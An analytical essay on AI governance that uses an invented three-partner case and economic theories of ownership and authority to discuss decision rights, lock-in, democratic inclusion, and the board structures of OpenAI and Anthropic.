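# Decision rights, lock-in and dissent in the governance of a powerful transformative technology

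## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

The governance of a transformative technology consists of the rules and institutions through which people decide how to build, use and restrain it. A technology is transformative if it could change the economy, military power and political order at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Most recent writing on the subject concerns advanced artificial intelligence, but much of the theory comes from older work on firms, voting and treaties, and many of the precedents come from nuclear weapons and satellites. All of this literature addresses three questions: who gets to decide, how actors of similar strength settle their conflicts, and which early choices will bind people long afterwards.

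### Three partners and one system

In an invented case, two states, Ardenia and Belmark, and a company called Corvane share one very capable AI system. Ardenia, the larger state, pays most of the bills and owns the data centre, which is on its territory. Belmark makes the specialised chips better than anyone else does. Corvane employs the engineers who know how to train the system. None of the three could have built it alone. They have signed a charter and set up a board on which each has a seat, but they have not agreed how the board will vote. They also have to decide what to build the system to do, who may use it, when to pause its development, who else may join, and how to change the rules they have just made.

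Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty attached, proposes a US-led coalition of states that would own a single AI project and hire one or more companies to develop the AI. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. The draft treaty requires a two-thirds majority for a list of "major decisions", including the AI's basic instructions, the timing of deployment, the exclusion of would-be members and amendments to the treaty.

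The partners in both cases hope to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does essentially all economically useful cognitive work as well as people. Definitions vary. Under the draft treaty's strict definition, the AI must do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* drops the cost condition and requires performance equal to the most capable humans on cognitive tasks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the decisions that very fast technological progress would force on people, requires only that AI outperform 90 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

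The definition of AGI has practical consequences once a treaty depends on it. Under the draft treaty, the founding rules expire at most five years after AGI arrives, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. If a system met the 90 per cent standard in 2032 but the treaty's own standard only in 2037, the choice of definition would move the deadline for new rules from 2037 to 2042. The treaty allows for an expert committee to rule on whether AGI has arrived, which would give that committee a good deal of power.

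Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The alignment target is the set of values, rules or instructions that developers build an AI system to follow. Ardenia, Belmark and Corvane might tell their system to obey the board, to refuse weapons work no matter who asks, or to promote the welfare of both populations. Each instruction would produce a quite different system. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and whoever has them can copy and run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall weights after publication. Anyone with a copy can also remove the safeguards more easily than a user without one could. Theft of the weights would have much the same effect. The report, the work of more than 100 independent experts, found no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

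### Four steps in a decision

The word "decide" covers several powers. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides the decision process into four steps: initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing which go ahead), implementation (carrying them out) and monitoring (measuring how the decision-makers performed and rewarding them accordingly). Fama and Jensen wanted to explain why large companies survive even though the people who run them risk little of their own money. A decision right is the recognised authority to take one of these steps for a given decision, so a different party can hold the right to each step.

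Suppose Corvane wants to open the shared system to hospitals in both states. Its engineers write the proposal, the board approves it, Corvane runs the service, and inspectors from Belmark check the error rates and can cut Corvane's fee. If Corvane did the checking as well, the board would still vote on every extension, but it would base its decisions on whatever Corvane chose to report.

Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation together as decision management, and ratification and monitoring as decision control. Managers who do not bear the financial results of their choices are more likely to act against the interests of those who do. Fama and Jensen therefore expect an organisation to give management and control of the same decision to different people when someone other than the managers bears the risk. Small firms are the exception, because one or a few people have the knowledge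 needed to run the business and it would be wasteful to set others over them. The usual solution is to make those people the owners, so that they bear the financial results of their own mistakes.

The four steps also apply to a shared AI system, because they are a good way to break down a decision. The explanation of why sound checks survive is less secure there. Fama and Jensen studied only private organisations that depend on voluntary contracts, in which the people who bear the leftover risk have agreed to bear it. A farmer in a third country who loses a livelihood to the shared system never agreed to that risk. The explanation also relies on competition, under which badly arranged organisations have higher costs and fail, so a project without rivals can stay badly arranged for a long time.

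### Who decides what the charter leaves out

No charter can list everything. For example, the partners might write careful clauses about hospitals, schools and tax offices, and Corvane might then discover that the system can design its own successor, which nobody had thought to cover.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, built a theory of the firm on gaps of this kind. A contract can assign specific rights by naming them, but naming all of them would cost too much. It may therefore be better for one party to buy all the rights that the contract does not mention, which is what Grossman and Hart mean by ownership. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, and new information then makes another print run profitable. The contract has no provision for a second run, so the owner of the printing press decides. Residual control is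 this authority over every matter that the founding contract, charter or treaty leaves unsettled.

Ownership matters even if the publisher and the printer can always negotiate. In Grossman and Hart's model, they negotiate at no cost and always reach an efficient choice given what each has already invested, but ownership changes who gets the gains and therefore how much each side is willing to invest beforehand. The model has two dates. At date 0 the parties sign a contract, and each then makes an investment too complex or too hard to verify for the contract to cover. At date 1 the parties face the choices that the contract left out. The owner of each asset may make the choices about that asset or sell the right to make them.

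For example, suppose Belmark can spend 40 billion on a chip factory that is useful only for the shared system, and the chips would be worth 60 billion to Belmark once installed. Building the factory would bring a net gain of 20 billion. But Ardenia owns the data centre, and once the factory is finished it can refuse to install the chips until Belmark hands over half of the 60 billion. Belmark foresees that it would spend 40 billion to get 30 billion, so it does not build the factory. If Belmark owned the data centre, it would keep the whole 60 billion and go ahead, but then Ardenia would have the same worry about the power stations it was planning.

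Economists call this the hold-up problem. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), illustrates it with a power plant built next to a coal mine. The contract specifies coal but not its ash content, and ten years later the mine's owner can charge a high price for switching to cleaner coal. A power company that expects this may build at an equal distance from several mines, even though transport will cost more. Belmark might likewise keep selling chips to rival projects.

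The power company could also buy the mine, but Hart notes that the purchase would not be worth much if the mine's manager were indispensable, because she could demand a huge raise to cooperate. Corvane's engineers are similarly indispensable. If Ardenia seized the data centre, it would still need them, at least until the system could do their work. Corvane would therefore lose bargaining power as its system improved.

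Under Forethought's proposal, the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, and any decision outside the list of major decisions would need only a simple majority. The United States would therefore hold residual control over everything not listed, including any matters the drafters overlooked. It is unclear whether this control would cover pausing development, which is not on the list, because a supermajority must agree the project's scaling policy, and that policy could contain rules about pauses. The core idea, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and let the United States run the rest from day to day.

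The alignment target also has gaps. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes the most obvious arrangement, in which the project's governing board has the last word whenever the AI's constitution gives unclear guidance or someone wants to change it. This authority would be broader than a printer's residual right over one press, because the board would control how the project's AI systems behave, including systems not yet built.

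Enforcement is a further difficulty. The owner of a printing press can usually rely on a court, but no court could make the stronger of Ardenia and Belmark obey. A clause giving Belmark a veto would do little if Ardenia's soldiers guarded the building. Forethought therefore adds physical controls to the legal ones. Leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and unlocking them would require at least two thirds of the founders. The proposal includes splitting the weights only if engineers can make it work, which is uncertain.

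### Why ordinary regulation is a poor guide

A government that regulates medicines is more powerful than the companies it regulates. Neighbouring countries can try other rules, and years of experience with similar drugs help the government judge a new drug. The partners in the invented case may have none of these advantages.

Control of the technology may bring power over other people, including those meant to oversee whoever controls it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among its main risks, and *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) counts concentration of power among strong actors as one of three new categories of catastrophic risk. Forethought presents the most extreme scenario as plausible but speculative: the first project to reach superintelligence quickly builds an army, disarms its rivals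 without bloodshed and stops anyone else from catching up. Forethought also allows that bottlenecks may slow progress and competitors may soon draw level. Monitoring works when the monitor can still penalise the manager, and even without such a takeover, a moderate lead in cyberattack or surveillance might put that ability in doubt.

Some settings also have to be the same for everyone. Unlike speed limits, public access to the model's weights cannot differ between Ardenia and Belmark, because a copy released in one country is available in the other. One partner also cannot pause a shared training run while the other continues it. Other settings can differ. Developers already let customers fine-tune some models, which means training them further for a particular purpose, so Belmark's hospitals could have a version that suits Belmark's doctors. The hard disputes are about settings the partners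 cannot adjust separately, because the losing side has to live with the winner's choice.

David Collingridge used the car to illustrate a general dilemma about when to control a technology. In 1908, the design of cars was easy to change, but their effect on city air was impossible to foresee. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, early control fails for lack of knowledge, and by the time the knowledge arrives, groups with an interest in the technology have formed and obstruct control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI and adds that hasty rules can entrench measures that do not work.

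Collingridge's dilemma is too strong if taken literally, because it implies that no technology can be controlled. Governments did eventually regulate car exhaust, though late and at some expense. Knowledge and entrenchment both grow gradually, so there may be a period when people know enough to act and change is still practical. With AI, this period could be very short. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a thought experiment in which the century after 1925 runs at ten times its real speed. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The forecast behind the exercise, that AI will compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, may well be wrong. But even a smaller acceleration would shorten the time for deliberation, because people would not think or negotiate any faster.

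### From the first charter to later objections

The charter has no clause on what happens if talks between Ardenia and Belmark fail. Ardenia wants the system to start designing its successor, and Belmark wants a one-year pause. Without an agreement, the work continues in Ardenia's data centre, so Belmark has to offer something. It offers Ardenia the final say on the successor's alignment target in return for a three-month delay and a share of the revenue. If the data centre had been in Belmark and under its control, the work would have been stopped when the talks began, and Ardenia would have had to make concessions. The charter's drafters may have chosen the site for its cheap electricity.

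Both states may prefer this bargain to none, but it settles much more than a delay. Ministries, armies and firms reorganise their work around the successor, and Ardenia uses it to train the next system with the same target. Each year fewer people have both a reason and the means to reopen the question, and the arrangement moves closer to lock-in, the point at which most of the alternatives are no longer achievable. A rival project or a change of government could still upset it. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists agreements to share power as one of the solutions that are feasible only if people work on them before rapid progress begins. Ardenia has more reason to accept limits before it knows that it will win.

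Forethought's draft treaty deals with this by limiting its rules to a fixed period and requiring the parties to renegotiate them. That helps, although the parties will enter the second negotiation with whatever strength the first rules gave them.

In the meantime much depends on dissent, in which someone bound by a decision, or needed to carry it out, disagrees with it openly or through their actions. Belmark can hold back the next shipment of chips. Corvane's engineers can refuse to start a training run, and an inspector can publish test results that the board wants kept quiet. Courts and elections may also correct a mistake, but usually only after someone objects. The chip embargo and the engineers' refusal have force because the project still needs chips and engineers. Once Ardenia has all the chips it wants and the system can do the engineers' work, the board can proceed despite the same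 objections.

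## Who has a claim to take part in the decision

Belmark can withhold chips and Corvane's engineers can refuse to work, so the board has practical reasons to listen to them. The farmer in a third country whose livelihood the shared system destroys has no such leverage, so any case for giving the farmer a say must rest on a claim to take part. Political theorists disagree about where such claims come from. The grounds usually proposed are having built or paid for the technology, having expertise, being a citizen of the host state, being affected by the decision, and being subject to the power that results.

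### Builders, experts and hosts

Ardenia paid most of the bills and Corvane did the work. Their case for control has two premises: whoever bears the cost and risk of making something is entitled to control it, and nobody will bear such costs again if outsiders can vote to take the results. The hold-up problem gives the second premise some support, since Belmark would not build its factory if it expected Ardenia to take the gains. But investors need a return, which they can get without control. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a company whose shares all carry a right to profits but have 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Corvane's backers could get very rich from one-vote shares while other people decided whether the system should run Belmark's police.

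The argument from payment is also old. Earlier voting systems excluded people without property, partly on the view that political decisions concerned only taxpayers (Brighouse and Fleurbaey, *Democracy and Proportionality*), even though people without property also had to obey the laws.

John Stuart Mill wanted to give every educated person several votes because he thought the educated understood public questions better and judged them more impartially. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this, arguing that technical knowledge helps people judge whether a plan will work but does not make them better at understanding other people's interests or more willing to serve them. Experts should therefore gain influence by persuading voters, except in a group whose members all want the same thing and differ only in what they know.

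A Corvane engineer may know best how likely the system is to help someone make a virus, but has no special authority on whether a cure for dementia is worth that risk. In practice the two questions are hard to separate, because a finding that the system is "safe enough" includes both an estimate of the risk and a choice to accept it. Many people may be content to leave such findings to specialists. Support for rule by experts has grown since 2017 in most of the countries surveyed by Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

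Ardenia's citizens can argue that they should take part because they live beside the data centre, an enemy would bomb their territory first, and they can vote out the ministers who oversee the project. These are good reasons to include them, but they do little to justify excluding everyone else. Some theorists would still include only Ardenians, because they take the self-governing community as given, whether by history, sentiment or an earlier decision. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, calls this the communitarian view and thinks it leads to absurdity. If who belongs is not a question for democratic theory, a community in which one person in a thousand can vote is no less democratic than one in which every adult can. It would also follow that nobody could have demanded votes for women in the name of democracy.

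### The all-affected principle

Roman law had a maxim that what touches all should be approved by all. Warren (2017) observes in *The All Affected Interests Principle* that this idea has entered democratic theory over the last several decades. The argument is that people without a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are at the mercy of forces they cannot control, so everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a part in making it.

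The principle is hard to apply. Suppose the board votes against offering the shared system to hospitals in a poorer neighbouring state. If only people affected by the actual decision may vote, nobody can determine who is eligible until the vote is over. The neighbouring state's patients might not be eligible at all, because their lives go on as before, even though a yes vote would have saved some of them.

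A board deciding a yes-or-no question about the system could include everyone whom either answer would affect. But who is affected depends on the question, and someone had to choose it. Asking whether to sell the system to a neighbouring country's army, for example, would affect different people. Choosing the question is itself a decision that needs an electorate. Theorists call this the boundary problem. According to Arrhenius's *Democratic boundary problem*, they wrote very little about it before the 1980s.

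Goodin proposed in 2007, and again in 2011, that the electorate should include everyone whom any possible decision, arising from any possible agenda, would probably affect. This avoids the circularity, because the electorate no longer depends on what the board discusses or decides. It also gives almost everyone in the world a vote on almost every decision. Goodin accepts this as an ideal, but grants that a worldwide franchise may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people's sympathies are so limited. He sees no harm in including people with nothing at stake, because he expects them to vote at random and make no difference to the outcome.

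Random votes do not cancel exactly. If 8 billion people voted by tossing a coin, one side would typically lead by about 90,000 votes. If a decision mattered to only 10,000 people, who all agreed, and everyone else voted at random, the 10,000 would get their way only about 54 per cent of the time. This would be a serious defect in a vote on where to put a cooling plant, but it hardly matters for a training run that might endanger everyone, because few people have nothing at stake.

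*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one but finds that it defeats the principle's original purpose. Theorists wanted the principle to draw boundaries between groups of decision-makers, which it cannot do if it includes nearly everybody.

Subjection to power is a narrower ground for a claim. On this view, whoever makes and enforces rules for other people owes them a part in making those rules. Leaving someone worse off does not create that obligation, so a baker who loses customers to a better baker has no right to vote on the rival's recipes. The farmer may have no claim either, since nobody has ordered the farmer to do anything. Tourists raise the opposite problem, because they must obey a country's road rules but cannot vote on them. Goodin treats them as an exception that fits a wider rule, which gives the vote to people who intend to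 stay.

A very powerful project could make the two grounds coincide. Forethought thinks the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Everyone would then have to obey it and nobody could leave, so even the narrower ground would support a worldwide electorate. But people would need a say before the project gained that power, when it would not yet be giving them orders.

### Votes in proportion to stakes

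Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, rather than equal. A person's stake is how much difference the options make to her interests, meaning her flourishing and not just her money. Strong feelings alone do not give her a stake. Equal votes suit national elections because citizens have roughly equal stakes in them. Someone with no stake in a matter gets no vote on it, and someone who alone has a stake in a matter, such as what she herself thinks, decides it alone. The principle therefore settles both who may vote and how much each vote should count. They also think it calls for some kind of world government, because so many issues now have worldwide effects.

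They support the idea with a theorem. Let I(x) measure how well a person fares under option x, and let f be a concave function, which means that a given improvement counts for more when the person is badly off. In a choice between x and y, each person's vote has the weight

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

If everyone votes in their own interests, x wins exactly when the sum of f(I(x)) over all voters is greater than the sum of f(I(y)). The supporters' weights add up to the total gain from choosing x, and the opponents' weights to the total loss.

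For example, automating a port might bring six people in Ardenia a gain of 1 each and four dockers in Belmark a loss of 3 each, measured after applying f. The plan would pass by six to four with equal votes but fail by twelve to six with weighted votes. Weighting also prevents the paradox in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A, because it ranks the options by a single total score for each.

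Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that officials who can measure people's stakes precisely still need a vote, because a stake gives the size of a person's interest but not its direction. Officials could know that all of Belmark's citizens have a great deal at stake in a one-year pause and still not know how they would vote on it.

This only partly answers the boundary problem. The weights change with every pair of options, so somebody still has to choose the options, and somebody has to measure the stakes. Whoever measured them would be very powerful, and every government would have a reason to exaggerate its own. Ardenia, for example, would say that a pause threatened its survival. Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer their principle as a guide and do not insist on exact proportions. It is useful as a guide because it rules out giving no weight to people with much to lose, but the board could not use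 it to decide whether the farmer should have half a vote or two.

Unequal votes may also create a hierarchy. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* quotes the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who holds that a procedure that gives anyone a say should give everyone an equal say, but it defends unequal votes where stakes differ. The defence is convincing when the weights vary from one issue to the next, because a docker with three votes on the port and one on everything else does not belong to a ruling class. A state with extra votes on every question would come much closer to being a ruling class.

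### Eight democracies or eight billion people

In a January 2026 note, Forethought argues for a coalition of democracies over a project governed by the whole world. It assumes that the project might turn into a world government, and does not claim that a coalition is best all things considered. The likely members are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. One reason for preferring a coalition is that it is more feasible. Global democracy would require the United States to give up a lot of power, and pressing for it might lead the Americans to go ahead alone.

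Forethought also thinks that the gain from including everyone may be small. It wants decision-makers with a variety of moral views, so that at least some of them are thoughtful and they have to compromise. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Going from the eight countries' roughly 750 million people to all 8 billion adds about one more.

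This way of counting gives every tenfold increase the same value. Replacing a dictator with a junta of ten generals would then be almost as great an improvement as adding the 7 billion people outside the coalition. That is hard to accept as a measure of fairness, but it makes more sense as a measure of moral variety, since additional people mostly repeat views that others already hold. In that case, though, the benefits of adding people should run out much sooner. A random sample of 1,000 people would almost certainly include someone with any view that one person in a hundred holds. Beyond that, how people are chosen matters more than how many there are, and the eight countries are a poor sample because they are all rich and none is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

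A Kenyan could add that a vote helps to protect the person who has it, as well as adding to a pool of opinions, and that the last person to gain that protection needs it as much as the first. On this view, the important fact about the coalition is that it leaves out nine tenths of humanity. The feasibility argument does not answer this complaint, because people keep their claim even when a stronger party refuses to honour it. At most, the argument justifies the coalition as the best arrangement available, and the people outside are still owed something. Forethought wants them to receive major benefits and credible assurances of their sovereignty, partly because they might otherwise steal the model weights or attack the project. They would have to trust the members to keep their word.

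Forethought's most controversial reason, by its own ranking, is that global democracy might increase the risk of authoritarianism. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 per cent in the likely member states. The survey appears to be the one in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), where the median across the 24 countries was also 31 per cent, ranging from 8 per cent in Sweden to 85 per cent in India. The 64 per cent figure probably comes from weighting countries by population. India has about two fifths of the combined population and would account for more than half of the 64 points.

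That weighting suits a discussion of one person, one vote, but the inference from the survey is weak. Respondents could approve of several systems, and most also viewed representative democracy favourably. The question was about their own country, not a world body, and the survey did not cover China or Russia. Support was also substantial in the likely member countries. The Independent gives Pew Research Center's figures as 32 per cent for the United States and 37 per cent for the United Kingdom. Pew found 47 per cent support among Britons with below-median incomes, against 27 per cent among the rest, yet nobody treats this as a reason to take the vote away from poorer Britons.

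Forethought has a better argument for including several governments. Suppose each leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and four leaders would have to cooperate to do it. The chance that all four want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. This figure holds only if the leaders' ambitions are independent, but authoritarian movements often learn from each other. It also depends on the voting rule, because under the draft treaty the United States could carry any unlisted decision alone, so the risk on those decisions would still be 20 per cent.

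Bostrom favours companies whose shares people and governments around the world can buy. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to compare this arrangement with a US national project. The coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction p of humanity shares control equally and everyone else has none, the coefficient is 1 − p. Americans make up 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a national project scores about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global stock ownership, which would make open shareholding slightly more equal.

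Bostrom assumes that all Americans would have the same influence over the national project, which is generous to it. But the figure for shareholding describes who owns stocks in general, and it measures influence only if every share carries one vote. In his example, some shares carry 1,000 votes. If founders held 1 per cent of the company's shares as 1,000-vote shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would cast 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence per person, and asks which realistic alternative would give them more. Forethought's coalition would not give them more. If its 750 million people shared control equally, the coefficient would be about 0.91, much the same as for open shareholding.

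The two measures give very different impressions of the same arrangements:

| Who shares control equally | People | Factors of ten above one ruler | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| US citizens | 340 million | 8.5 | 0.96 |
| Citizens of the eight democracies | 750 million | 8.9 | 0.91 |
| Everyone | 8 billion | 9.9 | 0.00 |

A US project would go 86 per cent of the way from dictatorship to global democracy if we measure the number of people sharing power in factors of ten, but 4 per cent of the way on the Gini scale. Factors of ten are a suitable measure when the concern is a dictator, and that concern is a good reason to want more than one government in charge. But they are a poor guide to how much the 7 billion people outside the project would lose.

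### Future people, animals and digital minds

Most of the people affected by a lasting decision may not have been born yet. Goodin considers giving them guardians, as the law does for children, but doubts that this would work for long. If everyone has two children and a generation lasts 30 years, a person alive today will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation. (Goodin mistakenly gives 256.) Nobody can know much about a thousand strangers three centuries away, or feel specially responsible for them. He therefore prefers legal duties towards the future, perhaps with a commissioner who can complain when the state breaks them. He sees these duties as limits on what a majority may do. He also denies that one electorate may bind a later one, which would count against any alignment target that nobody could change afterwards.

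Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give trustees the voting power of people who cannot represent themselves. If future people greatly outnumber the living, whoever appointed their trustees could control every decision. They avoid this by letting the whole electorate represent future generations. But this multiplies everyone's vote by the same number, which changes nothing unless voters think about the future.

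*Defining the demos* rejects the search for proxies. It argues that democracy is about people acting together, so only agents can have a vote, and not everything with interests is an agent. It proposes instead to restrict what an electorate may do, just as a person's freedom does not include a right to injure others. This seems right for animals, because a ban on cruelty protects a pig more reliably than a trustee whom the other voters can outvote.

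Digital minds, meaning AI systems with morally important interests of their own, would be a harder case if they came to exist, because they might also be agents. Forethought points out that under one person, one vote, a country could take control by rapidly multiplying its digital citizens. It therefore favors fixing each country's share of the votes, though it admits that the shares could end up far out of line with populations. Fixed shares would not solve the problem within a country, where a developer that chooses what its systems value also chooses how they would vote, and could add as many voters as its computers can run. Protecting digital minds from mistreatment without giving them votes would avoid creating this incentive for developers.

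### Excluded countries and public consent

AI developers work mainly in rich northern countries. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues expect AI's effects to fall disproportionately on poorer countries with long-standing vulnerabilities such as weak state institutions. If they are right, voting in proportion to stakes would give those countries more weight than their populations alone would justify, while the coalition would give them none.

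Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, similarly object that others are building the rules for advanced AI without substantial African input. They note that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Safety tests developed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to places with different languages and infrastructure, so excluding African countries can also make the rules worse.

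But their main criticism is of African governments. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten states and the African Union, along with national AI strategies from thirteen countries. Economic development was a priority almost everywhere. Where officials discussed risks, they focused on disinformation, privacy and biased algorithms, and largely ignored the concentration of power. Iluobe and Selvan caution that official language does not measure what governments do. It is even less direct evidence of what Africans want.

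A government that neglects these risks does not lose its claim to a say, since governments in rich countries neglect risks too. But the findings suggest that wider membership might not produce more caution. Governments that see AI as a way to catch up could well vote with Ardenia against Belmark's pause.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which demands public consent more directly. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can proceed safely and controllably. This would give the public something like a right to ratify the decision. The statement does not specify whose support would count, how strong it would have to be or who would measure it. An American government might be satisfied with strong support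 within the United States, even though that would mean little to a Kenyan.

Opinion polls are the cheapest way to measure support, but the answers depend heavily on the form of the question. When Pew Research Center asked people about rule by a strong leader or the military, a median of 31 per cent across countries approved of at least one. When it asked an open question about what would improve their democracy, no more than 1 per cent in any country proposed replacing it with a non-democratic system. Answers to a poll on superintelligence could similarly depend on whether the question mentioned cures for disease or loss of control. Even a carefully worded poll records only opinions. People consent to a project in a stronger sense if they can refuse and their refusal would oblige the developers to stop.

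## Who holds control in company, national and international projects

Suppose the charter lets Belmark block the release of any new version of the shared system. On a Thursday, Corvane's engineers send the board a 600-page safety report and ask for an answer by Monday. Belmark's representative cannot check the report in four days and has no particular reason to distrust it, so she votes yes. Belmark has what Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call formal authority, the right to decide, while Corvane has real authority, effective control over the decision.

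Those who have the right to make decisions often don't control them. Shareholders have little control over company directors, who may do what the top executives want, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. Any comparison of company, national and international projects therefore has to consider both who would have the right to make decisions and who would actually control them.

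### How a board can lose control and keep its rights

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal (the board) and an agent (Corvane) face several possible plans that look alike until someone studies them. The board learns what the plans are worth with probability E, and Corvane with probability e. Either can raise its own probability by working harder, at increasing cost. An informed board picks its favourite plan, worth B to it. An uninformed board accepts Corvane's favourite, which is worth only αB to the board, where α is at most 1 and measures how well their interests match. If neither has learned anything, nothing goes ahead. With g(E) as the cost of the board's effort, the board can expect

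EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

Suppose the board understands one plan in five and Corvane understands nine in ten. The board then makes the choice 20 per cent of the time, Corvane gets its favourite plan 72 per cent of the time, and nothing happens in the remaining 8 per cent. If the board hired inspectors and came to understand three plans in five, Corvane's share would fall to 36 per cent. Corvane would also have less reason to study the plans, because its findings would affect the outcome only 40 per cent of the time instead of 80. Checking more therefore gives a board more control but reduces its agent's initiative. If their interests differ enough, the agent may also stop sharing what it knows, for fear that the board will use it to overrule the agent.

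Real authority shifts to the agent when the principal has too many decisions to study or too little time, or when several principals have to agree before they intervene. An AI project could easily meet all of these conditions.

The model makes rubber-stamping look safer than it would be here. Aghion and Tirole generally assume that the agent's favourite plan is at least somewhat good for the principal, so an uninformed board is better off accepting it. If the plan might help someone make a virus, an uninformed board may be better off refusing. The model also assumes that an informed principal gets her way. But Aghion and Tirole quote an older definition by the economist Herbert Simon, under which a boss has authority only over the actions that the worker is willing to let the boss choose.

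### OpenAI's board before and after 2023

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board could still dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman came back four days later and that most of the directors who had removed him left.

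Simon's definition explains the result. The board had the right to dismiss Altman and used it, but it could not make the staff work for a new chief executive or make investors keep paying. If the staff had left, the board would have had full legal control of a company with hardly any engineers. Ignorance of the kind in Aghion and Tirole's model does not explain the result, because the board did exercise its right.

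An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about safety, led to the dismissal, so it goes too far to call the episode a failure of AI safety oversight, as people often do. Employees who backed Altman might have acted differently if the board had shown them evidence of a dangerous model.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the shares but can appoint and remove every director. A memorandum with California's attorney general confirms this power and allows the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

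Normally, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee has a strong formal right to overrule that decision, but to use it, the committee has to notice a problem and understand it. Its real authority therefore depends on how much it can find out for itself.

It is also unclear whether its members would want to use the right. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, prefers the settlement to earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly to hand out grants. But many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and she thinks it is hard for them not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Partly to meet this concern, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board.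 Paul Christiano, who became a Foundation director in September 2026, attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. The company has also recruited from finance. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reports that the heads of Nubank and BNY joined its boards in July, ahead of a possible stock market listing in 2027.

The Foundation has a large financial stake in the outcome. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that puts its size at $167 billion. Most of that sum is presumably OpenAI stock. If so, a halt that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the Foundation up to $17 billion.

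The staff can still walk out after the restructuring. But delaying one model is a smaller demand than dismissing a popular chief executive, so they may be much more willing to accept it.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation. Former OpenAI employees founded it, and it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its main innovation is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains the original design, which gave the trustees a special class of shares that let them elect a gradually increasing number of directors. The trustees can now appoint and remove four of the seven directors.

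The listing added further classes, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share, 49.9 per cent of general votes in all | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, jointly | 50.1 per cent of general votes | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
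| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Generally none | Yes |

The founders' votes also decide who fills the other three board seats. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a majority of the seven founders directs the single Class F share, so four founders who agree can outvote all public investors on general matters.

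The trust cannot itself dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. It would have to act through the directors it appoints. They outnumber the founders' three directors by one, so the trust would lose the vote if one of them sided with the founders' directors. The trust could replace that director, but perhaps not in time to affect the decision. It is also unclear which decisions must go to the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

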